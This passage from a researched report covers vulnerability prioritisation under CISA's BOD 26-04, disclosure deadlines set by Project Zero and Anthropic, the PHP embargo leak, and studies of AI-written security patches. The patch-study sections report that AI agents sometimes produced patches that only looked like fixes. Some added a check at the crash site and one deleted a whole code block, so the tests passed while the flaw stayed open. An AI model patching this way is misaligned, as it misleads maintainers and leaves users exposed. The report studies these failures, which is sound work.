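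Nobody has yet published a comparable test under current conditions. Both groups of flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied came out before the surge that followed Mythos Preview's launch, and in June 2026 FIRST replaced the version of EPSS they tested.

Combining methods doesn't remove the disagreements. In a comparison described in *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), only five of 600 Microsoft flaws made the top 100 under all four methods tested: CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own index. In the 2025 test, a team that worked through both the CVSS and EPSS lists would have handled 3,570 flaws instead of 1,919 and caught three more exploited ones than with EPSS alone.

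### CISA's Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to set their patching deadlines with an SSVC table. Its 2021 directive had set deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue regardless of which machines they were on. The new directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), aims to fix high-risk flaws quickly while deferring low-risk ones, and warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

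An agency's deadline depends on four questions, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines:

- **Exposure:** can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **KEV status:** is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Technical impact:** would an attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

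The four answers produce 16 combinations.

| Exposed | Automatable | Impact | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days + forensics |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days + forensics |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days + forensics |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
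| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |

The directive sets a three-day deadline for five of the 16 combinations of its four criteria, including one for flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Some summaries wrongly suggest that a flaw must meet all four criteria for the deadline to apply.

"Next upgrade" stands for CISA's "fix on system upgrade". An agency can leave the flaw until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, so there is no fixed date. Even a flaw that would give an attacker total control can wait that long if the machine isn't exposed, attackers can't automate the attack and CISA hasn't listed the flaw.

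Where the table calls for forensics, the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the schedule in the accompanying guidance. Staff should work out within two hours of a listing whether it calls for an investigation. Within a day, they should save any evidence that would be lost if a computer were switched off, and then apply the patch. They should produce a report within three days.

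#### When the clock starts and how deadlines change

The deadline is counted in calendar days, starting when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency finds it on a machine and enters it in the government's monitoring dashboard, whichever comes first. The start date doesn't depend on when a patch is released, as CIQ's *Three days to remediate* points out, so the deadline can pass before there is anything to install.

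A flaw's deadline changes whenever one of the four answers does. Suppose an agency runs Larkpix on a public web server and on an internal archive, and that attackers can automate an attack on the false-width flaw and gain total control. The agency has three days to fix the web server and 60 to fix the archive. If it takes the web server off the internet, it has 60 days to fix that server too. If CISA then lists the flaw, the agency must fix both machines within three days and run a forensic check on each.

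CISA tried the table on one large agency's data, according to Tenable. Counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case, about 1% fell into the three-day tier, and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. That makes the shortest deadline look achievable for most agencies, though an agency with more machines on the internet would have a larger share of urgent cases.

#### Gaps in the table

CISA says it publishes the answers on KEV status, automation and impact for every CVE record, so agencies would only have to determine exposure. But Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found that in June 2026 CISA had supplied its SSVC answers for only 45.8% of records. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells the missing answers. Agencies could also ask an AI model to fill them in, but a study cited in *FORGE* found that language models agreed poorly with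 experts on SSVC questions and consistently overestimated.

The table also treats each flaw separately, but attackers often combine several. Securin's *SSVC just got teeth* gives the example of a flaw in an exposed web server and another in the system that handles logins on the internal network. Neither is in the KEV catalogue, and the agency may defer both, but together they could let an attacker on the internet take control of the whole network.

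A third gap is that technical impact measures how much control an attacker gains over the software but leaves out what the software is used for. A server that holds hospital records and one that holds the canteen menu get the same deadline if the four answers match. Fuller versions of SSVC include a question about the effect on safety and essential services, which an agency could use to decide which of two urgent machines to fix first.

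Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting these deadlines, and FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. No results yet show whether they can keep up. CISA has already set comparably short deadlines in emergencies. In *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that on Tuesday 27 October, agencies had until that Thursday to deal with PHP flaws that could let attackers take over web servers without a password.

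### What if anyone can find any flaw?

Sistany raises a more basic objection to all such rankings. In his view, three of CISA's four criteria (exposure, KEV status and automation) are stand-ins for the chance that someone else will find the flaw. CISA's table puts a deep design flaw on an internal system at the bottom, which made sense when few people could find such a flaw, but AI makes finding one much easier. The criteria are also public, so attackers can work out which flaws agencies are likely to leave unfixed.

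A small calculation shows when this matters. A flaw's expected damage is roughly

chance that attackers find it × chance that they can use it × damage if they do.

In a hypothetical example, an obvious flaw would do 10 units of damage, a hard-to-find one would do 60, and attackers can exploit any flaw they find.

| | Obvious flaw | Deep flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery before AI | 50% | 5% |
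| Expected damage before AI | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of discovery with AI | 90% | 50% |
| Expected damage with AI | 9 | 30 |

Before AI, the obvious flaw deserved attention first, but with AI the deep flaw is more than three times as important. The order would have stayed the same if AI had doubled both flaws' chances of being found. It changes because the obvious flaw's chance was already too high to rise much. The gap in discoverability therefore shrinks, and the difference in damage matters more.

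Sistany's objection therefore applies mainly to flaws that aren't public yet. Once a flaw has a CVE record, anyone can read about it, but attackers still use very few of these flaws. EPSS and the KEV catalogue help teams judge which ones, but they cover only flaws with CVE records, so they can't rank the thousands of unpublished findings that maintainers are holding. For those, a team has to rely on severity, exposure, reachability and its own knowledge of the damage an attack could do.

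Cheap AI also weakens one criterion for published flaws. As models get better at building and running attacks, the answer to the automation question will more often be yes. If it were always yes, the two "next upgrade" rows would no longer apply, and any flaw missing from CISA's list would have a 60-day deadline on an internal machine. At the agency CISA studied, that would put a date on more than 60% of cases that currently have none. CISA would have to find another way to defer them, or agencies would need far more capacity.

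Exposure would still separate urgent cases from the rest. Sistany is right that exposed systems attract more searching, but exposure also determines whether an attacker who already knows about a flaw can reach it. Taking a machine off the internet lengthens the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other answers. According to Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders*, it moves 76.7% of a machine's flaws to a longer deadline. Isolation gives weaker protection once an attacker is inside the network, which is why the table sets the same deadline for exposed and internal machines when a listed flaw is automatable and gives total control.

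Reachability and damage don't depend on how many people can find a flaw either. If a printer never opens pictures from strangers, a better AI model won't change that, although a software update might. An attack on the hospital's records would do more harm than an attack on its canteen menu, however the attacker learned of the flaw. Reachability and damage are specific to each organisation, so assessing them takes more work than looking up a published score.

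## How long should a finder wait before publishing an unfixed flaw?

Operators can only rank flaws they know about. Before a flaw has a CVE record, often only its finder and the software's maintainers know about it, and the finder usually decides how long to keep it private. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls a 90-day wait the industry standard. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines.

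If finders published flaws at once, attackers could use them before anyone had written a fix. But if finders waited as long as the maker liked, the maker would have little reason to hurry, because customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. A deadline gives the maker time to write a fix and a reason to hurry, but only if the finder publishes when it runs out. Tech Brew reports that Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 after Google kept rigidly to its 90-day deadline and published a flaw.

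### How likely is someone else to find it?

Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. By the older estimate mentioned earlier, others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year. If the chance is the same every day, the chance of rediscovery within *t* days is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(*t*/365).

That comes to about 1.4% in 90 days. AI has probably raised the rate, but nobody knows by how much, so the last column uses an assumed rate ten times as high.

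| Days kept private | Older estimate | Ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 45 | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| 90 | 1.4% | 13.5% |

The finders who are shortening their deadlines don't provide recent measurements of the rediscovery rate, which would be far more useful than a supposition. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" without giving the rate.

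The best-documented recent case of rediscovery is the flaw in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. The security firm Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day, 11 August 2026, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it 13 days later. One case can't give a rate, and this one was hardly a random coincidence. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, so several well-equipped teams were searching the same code in the same weeks. All of them also told the maintainers, whereas the risk to users depends on how often attackers rediscover a flaw, which is rarer and even harder to measure.

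### The two new policies

From 2021, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to write a fix, plus 30 days for users to install it before it published the details. It ended the extra 30 days on 13 November (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*) and now publishes on day 90 whether or not a fix exists. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a maker releases a fix on day 47, which leaves users 43 days to install it. If a maker takes all 90 days, users have no time to install the fix before the details are public.

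Anthropic announced its own change three days later. The terms below come from that announcement and from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high flaws, 45 for others |
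| Early fix | Details still come out on the deadline | Full technical details 30 days after the fix |
| More time | Rare exceptions, five in 12 years | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Project Zero changed its policy partly because its own staff were running short of time. They now find several flaws a week in software where they used to find a few a year. They often had to contact a maker several times about a single flaw to agree on whether it had been fixed. A set date removes the need for that agreement and lets both sides automate the process.

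Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because, Silvanovich argues, severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But severity does affect how much harm follows if the finder publishes before there is a fix. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws, which puts the most pressure on maintainers when a quick repair matters most but risks exposing the worst flaws first. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw moderate instead of high gains 15 days.

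Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those OSS-Scanner sent to curl.

### Can maintainers fix a flaw in 30 days?

Many makers can't currently fix flaws within 30 days. Makers take a median of at least 96 days to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and even Chrome's developers typically need more than 30.

Some projects think the later part of a 90-day wait achieves little. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline to 30 days for flaws reported since August 2026. The reason, quoted in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Bachmeyer, 2026), is that most GNOME maintainers who fix a flaw before the deadline do so within the first 30 days. If the others never fix theirs, another 60 days of secrecy only gives attackers more time to find the flaws. This argument depends on repairs being either quick or never made, so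 it doesn't suit a project whose repairs usually take two months.

A rough calculation suggests that a shorter deadline helps only if few makers miss it. Suppose the deadline is 90 days and makers fix 100 flaws, all on the last day. If others find flaws at ten times the older rate, they will find 13 or 14 of these before the fix. Now suppose the deadline is 30 days, most makers finish on day 30, and the rest still need 90. If 5 makers miss the deadline, about 9 or 10 flaws get out before they are fixed, counting the 5 that are published and those that others find. If 20 miss it, about 24 get out, which is more than under the 90-day deadline.

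The shorter deadline is better only if fewer than about 9% of makers miss it. This threshold equals the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw during the extra 60 days, so it would be 1% at the older rediscovery rate and 62% at a hundred times that rate.

The calculation crudely treats publication and rediscovery as equally harmful. Publishing a flaw informs every attacker at once, but it also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. Still, many makers typically take over 90 days to repair a flaw, so far more than 9% would miss a 30-day deadline unless they sped up a great deal. The case for 30 days therefore depends mainly on whether the deadline speeds up repairs.

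#### Objections from makers and maintainers

The makers that Project Zero consulted worried that if it cut the deadline immediately, users would suffer while makers were still improving their processes. They also worried that makers might fix the flaws that Project Zero reported before more serious ones from other finders, and that some might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is therefore spreading the reduction over nearly 14 months. This gives makers time to prepare, but in 2028 any maker that still can't fix everything within 30 days will again be under pressure to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. Anthropic gave only about six weeks' notice, although it offers extensions and sends suggested patches where it can.

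In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Holt (2026), a volunteer, accepts that a small project may not need 90 days but objects to finders publishing a flaw with no warning. Even if AI writes the fix, he needs time to test and release it. He adds that another person with a language model could find the flaw, "but that doesn't mean they are actually looking."

Larkpix has a fair case for a longer wait. A library that hardly anyone searches has a low rediscovery rate, so its users lose less from the delay. Its two volunteers also need the time more than Google does. This case gets weaker as searching gets easier, because a finder can scan thousands of obscure projects as easily as Anthropic scanned its hundreds. For now, a single deadline for every project is probably too long for some and too short for others. Anthropic's 14-day extension helps a little with this problem, unlike Project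 Zero's fixed dates.

#### The wait before the report

Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project. This protects volunteers, but it means some flaws wait to be reported, and the countdown to publication doesn't start until they are.

Suppose a finder has confirmed 60 flaws in Larkpix and the volunteers agree to take five a month. The last five reports go out after 11 months. At ten times the older rate, someone else has about a 50% chance of finding each of those five flaws before a 90-day deadline expires, and a 44% chance with a 30-day deadline. The shorter deadline helps only a little because most of the wait comes before the report. Sending all 60 reports at once would start every countdown immediately, but most of the flaws would become public without a fix.

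Anthropic hasn't always kept to its deadline after reporting, either. In June VulnCheck noted that 168 of Anthropic's findings would reach the 90-day deadline within the next month, and called this the real test of its policy. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some critical and high-severity flaws had passed 90 days without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30. It didn't say how many. Waiting may well have been right in each case, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass have less reason to expect Anthropic to keep to a shorter one.

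### PHP's broken embargo

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. In open-source projects, it is often informal. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) points out that GitHub's private advisories have no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the finder must agree on one themselves.

A flaw in PHP itself went through a long wait with no deadline, then a short wait that failed at the end. PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody could show how an attacker would use the flaw, and every possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The small security team, which decided by consensus, started and stopped work over many months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural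 failure." Deadlines exist to prevent this kind of delay, but no outside finder was threatening to publish.

The fix became the top priority after the reports of 11 August 2026, and staff eventually worked through weekends, but it took 71 days to release, until 21 October. The change touched 390 files, and the first version went up for review on 25 September (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). A finder who had applied the new deadlines strictly would have published the flaw well before the fix was released.

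| Deadline from 11 August | Publication | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 September | 41 days before |
| 30 days plus 14 | 24 September | 27 days before |
| 60 days | 10 October | 11 days before |
| 90 days | 9 November | 19 days after |

Both Anthropic and Project Zero allow exceptions, and a flaw that affects most of the web would be an obvious candidate for one. But the case shows that even a fully committed team can need more than 60 days to repair a flaw. A shorter deadline might have helped in 2024, when nobody felt much urgency, but by August 2026 it could hardly have made the team work faster.

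#### How the secret got out

PHP planned to release the patch on Thursday 22 October. It had given the patch to software distributors in advance so that their users could update immediately, but this meant that many more people knew about the flaws. On Tuesday the news appeared on a forum. The person who posted it hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Screenshots spread, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack.

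PHP moved the release to Wednesday. That morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, shipped the fix to its users before the official release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified shipping early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports aren't credible.

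It is uncertain whether attackers knew before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), but the attempt may have failed. The foundation found no working attack among the programs that circulated on Tuesday evening. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates mass activity to shortly after the release.

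The leak did less damage than it might have because the fix was almost ready. The release came about 23 hours after the first public mention of the two CVE numbers. A leak in early September would have left operators with nothing to install for weeks. Even so, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacked websites. Some people have since asked whether the industry overreacted, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses that question. The absence of a wave of hacked websites can't settle it, because the shutdowns and hurried updates may have prevented one.

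Operators also got worse advice from the leak than they would have from a planned announcement. Daubois, who works on PHP's security team, found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but mostly wrong about temporary protection. The most repeated advice applied to only one of the two flaws, and none of the articles he read mentioned the first measure recommended in PHP's advisory for the other flaw.

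Neither keeping a flaw secret nor acting quickly helps machines that can't get the fix. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) of which ran versions that no longer receive updates.

Two days after the October release, someone published another critical PHP flaw, and a fix wasn't ready until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November release fixed seven critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

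### When the fix reveals the flaw

As in the Larkpix example, attackers can work out a flaw from its repair, which weakens an embargo on the details. Open-source projects are especially exposed because anyone can read their code changes, sometimes before the fixed version is released. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn these changes into working attacks, so embargoes protect less and projects need to release fixes faster (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

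The publishing system WordPress released an emergency patch on a Friday in July 2026, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

Project Zero and Anthropic draw different conclusions from this. Silvanovich thinks it reasonable, "though imperfect," to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released. On that assumption, holding back the details after a patch gives users a false sense of safety, so Project Zero dropped its extra 30-day wait. Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch, down from 45, to give users time to install it.

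Attackers usually take longer than zero days, since public attack code for a typical flaw in 2026 appeared about five days after publication. Anthropic's wait may therefore delay less capable attackers, but it won't stop anyone with a good model, so operators shouldn't count on it. It is safer to treat the release of a fix as the publication of the flaw. Maintainers can test a fix privately and keep the gap between the public code change and the release as short as possible.

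### Proving who knew first

A finder that keeps a flaw secret may later want to prove when it found the flaw. Anthropic does this with hash commitments. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Anthropic writes down the details of a flaw, computes their hash and publishes only the hash. When it later publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

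By 2 November, Anthropic's public list had 7,349 of these entries, covering flaws it had reported or planned to report. A description that matches its hash must have been written by the time the hash appeared. The match doesn't prove the date next to the entry, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Publishing a hash also doesn't protect users, because a maintainer can't use it to fix the flaw.

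However, the list could help estimate the missing rediscovery rate. Each time someone else reports or publishes a flaw already on the list, Anthropic learns of a rediscovery and how long it took. If Anthropic published the number of rediscoveries along with the number of flaws it was holding at the time, other finders could base their deadlines on a measured rate.

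## Can automated repair and added funding keep up?

Shorter deadlines help users only if makers repair flaws faster. An AI model can now draft a patch for a few dollars, but someone still has to check whether the draft is good. Several companies have begun funding that work.

### What a correct patch must do

A patch has to remove the cause of the flaw, leave the rest of the software working, and fit the older versions that maintainers still support.

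Suppose the Larkpix proof of concept is a picture with a stated width of one pixel and far more data than that width allows. An AI model writes a patch that rejects any picture narrower than 20 pixels. The proof of concept no longer crashes the program, and the project's tests all pass because they use larger pictures. But an attacker can still exploit the flaw by stating a width of 30 pixels, and the web shop can no longer display its 16-pixel icons. A correct patch would check that the data fits in the reserved memory, whatever the stated width.

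Passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch works. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, and the proof of concept is one of many files that could trigger the flaw.

### How many AI patches hold up?

Lbath and colleagues report that three recent models fixed between 80% and 84% of the published flaws in the PatchEval benchmark. Fix rates are much lower in stricter tests on harder flaws.

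*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on repairing 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. For each flaw, the agent received the code, a crash report and an input that caused the crash. The researchers then generated other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and harmless inputs. An agent solved a task only if its patch stopped all the crashes and passed the project's own tests, and the patched program gave the same output on the harmless inputs as a correctly patched one would.

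| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped the related crashes too | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Replaying the original crash barely distinguishes these agents. With the same OpenHands software, GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5 scored almost the same on that test, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16 percentage points more tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task improved the best agent's result only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

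Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller checks. In 41 of them, it added a check near where the program crashed without fixing the cause. Another agent stopped a crash by deleting the whole block of code that read details of encrypted connections.

Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so the 59% success rate doesn't apply to flaws in general. But easier benchmarks can overstate the models' ability. On an older one, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' published fixes, which the models may have seen in training. Shen and colleagues altered the code in their own tasks to prevent this.

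#### The FLAWED study

A second test used real flaws that the models were unlikely to have seen. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the company's researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six flaws, including ones in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They called the study FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

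Each model made 540 attempts to fix each flaw, 20 for every combination of three working environments and nine prompts. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The attempts produced 6,480 patches, but the researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures.

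| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to attack | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

Bad instructions explain only a small part of this. With correct information alone, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%, and with wrong information it fell to 15%. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. One flaw was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed the user's text to an unsafe component. Both models often escaped certain characters before the text reached that component, marking them as ordinary text instead of commands. A sound fix would have replaced the component.

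The researchers picked hard cases. One of them, Keith Hoodlet, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that they wanted serious flaws less than two months old, so that the models wouldn't remember the fixes. Every complete fix also needed changes in several places. Results varied considerably from flaw to flaw, so six flaws are too few to establish a general failure rate.

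flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* calls the study false because, it says, the paper admits that its grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. That is a serious problem, but missed defects let bad patches pass, so the 26% would probably be too high. A better reason to expect higher rates elsewhere is that 1Password used default settings and cost limits, which it acknowledges may have held the models back. It also didn't test the strongest models of the time, as CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out.

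#### Results from a contest and from inside OpenAI

Human reviewers found similar problems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two simpler agents on the contest's flaws for comparison. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, reviewers found errors in 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's.

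*PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that competed in the final. It produced correct patches in 27 of 28 cases for flaws the organisers had planted, but in only 4 of 14 for flaws they hadn't. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason to be careful with success rates on planted flaws.

OpenAI reports far better results on its own systems. According to *The defender's window is closing*, Codex wrote all the patches in an internal security drive, and the company rolled back only 0.53% of them. The agents could test each patch on a running copy of the service, and more than 250 people took part. The payments company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days with agents writing the patches and people reviewing them, according to OpenAI's *defense factory playbook*.

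The rollback rate is consistent with the stricter tests because the two measure different things. A company rolls back a patch when it notices a problem, usually that something has stopped working. It might roll back the 20-pixel rule after customers complained about missing icons, but it would leave in place a patch that broke nothing but left another way to attack.

### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, sends open-source projects patches as well as reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that Trail of Bits engineers check every security finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write and test the fix. In early November, Trail of Bits' tracker covered 72 codebases.

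| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 |
| Issues still without a patch | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches merged | 472 |
| Patches still open | 207 |

The programme had patches for only a third of the issues. Maintainers had merged a little over 69% of those patches, so 23% of the issues had a merged fix. The other patches were all still open, so the final acceptance rate could be higher. Even if maintainers merged every patch, two thirds of the issues would remain unfixed.

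The tracker doesn't record why patches are missing. Engineers may have started with the worst flaws, and some maintainers prefer to write their own fixes. In the first week, the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged fixes for eight issues within hours, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*.

Lack of time is another likely reason. The programme offers each project a week of an engineer's time and has reported an average of about 29 issues per codebase. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about 1.4 hours to find, check and patch each one. Some projects have probably had more than a week, but a small team with very good models could still run out of time. The maintainers are busy too, and one said of the findings, "It will take us a while to get through them all."

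### After the merge

A merged patch may never reach the version that people use. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, said he had found thousands of "backport gaps", where maintainers had fixed a flaw in the code they were developing but hadn't added the fix to the latest release (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). He gave no exact count. These gaps are dangerous because the fix is public and the note attached to it often names the security advisory, so attackers know where to look.

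Nisimi blames manual work, noting that small teams concentrate on new features and that some create a label for changes that need backporting but never use it. AI could do much of this work. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers merged every backport that one agent submitted. The maintainers could use the help, since each kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000 flaws with CVE records, up from about 500, according to TechSpot (2026). They still have to decide which old versions to support.

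Operators then have to trust the update. In a survey of 308 people who work on software security, the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of a lack of time (22%). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), which reports these figures, was written by the head of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. This fear is reasonable if a fifth of patches change unrelated behaviour, as in the 1Password study. Regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work, would help. Trail of Bits is releasing a tool that lets AI agents do some of this testing.

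The survey also found that AI coding tools are adding to the work. About 60% of respondents said the tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, and each component needs its own updates. While 83% were worried about the volume of updates, only 44% felt prepared for it.

Automation already handles some updates well. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to their components, and only 3% of updates stopped the software from building. Another study they cite covered 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Programs that updated themselves silently still took 27 days to patch half of their machines, while programs that users had to update took 41. OpenAI also found a gap between the patches it had merged and the fixes running on its own systems.

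### Is writing the patch the slow part?

Sistany argued that the expensive part of repair lies outside writing the code. How much that matters depends on the share of the work that automation removes. If a team can fix 20 flaws a month and the share is *s*, its new capacity is

20 ÷ (1 − *s*).

If writing the code is a fifth of the work and AI does all of it, the team can fix 25 flaws a month. If it is half the work, the team can fix 40. To handle the 150 flaws a month in the earlier example of a sudden surge, automation would have to do 87% of the work, including most of the investigation, testing and release.

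The cost of drafting patches supports Sistany's view. 1Password's attempts cost $2.11 each with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. An average of 26% of the study's attempts were clean fixes, so a team needs about four attempts, costing roughly $10 in total, to get one. If an engineer at $150 an hour takes an hour to judge each attempt, checking them costs almost $600. Better models would reduce this cost by producing fewer bad patches. A reviewer who can't spot bad patches doesn't save money, because the flaw stays open.

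The Patch the Planet tracker seems to support the opposite view. Of the 1,583 issues without a merged fix, 1,376 (87%) had no patch at all, so most were not waiting for a maintainer to review one. But the patches it counts are finished work that an engineer has investigated and is willing to submit. Trail of Bits includes "writing a patch a maintainer will accept" among the tasks that have become the expensive part of security. Producing an acceptable patch still seems to take skilled time, even though typing the code is quick.

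An experiment could show whether a lack of patches is slowing repair. A finder with hundreds of confirmed flaws could attach a tested patch to half of its reports, chosen at random, and count how many flaws in each half were fixed in every supported version within 90 days. If far more of the flaws reported with patches were fixed, Sistany's claim would be wrong for those projects, at least when the finder has already tested the patches. If the two halves had similar results, more patches wouldn't help much. Comparing existing programmes can't settle this, because they differ in too many other ways.

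### What the money pays for

Funding for computing time, such as the usage credits Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing, mostly makes it cheaper to find flaws and draft patches. Credits would let the two Larkpix volunteers produce more candidate patches, but they would still have to review them in their spare time.

Patch the Planet pays for some of the missing work. Besides OpenAI credits and tools, it gives projects engineers who remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and write tests. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders go further and spend more on review, patches and backports than on new findings. They describe this as their own deduction, which is untested in the public records. It is consistent with the curl and Anthropic figures, though, which showed projects already receiving more findings than they could fix.

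A week of outside help can clear a small project's worst flaws and leave it with better tests. It helps less when a project keeps adding flaws in new code or has to backport every fix to several old versions for years. Those projects need someone permanent. Outside engineers also can't fully replace the maintainers, who know why the code works as it does and decide what goes into it.

Companies may also benefit from making a person or group responsible for AI threats. In the survey described by OpenSSF, 43% of teams that had done this fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams that hadn't. Those teams may also have more staff in general, which could explain part of the difference.

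### Removing whole classes of flaw

Gaynor argues that nobody can escape the current surge by fixing bugs one at a time. Some changes remove many flaws at once, including undiscovered ones, so maintainers never have to triage them.

#### Memory-safe languages

C and C++ let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this. If the volunteers had written Larkpix in safe Rust, a false width would at worst have stopped the program, and the attacker couldn't have used it to run their own code.

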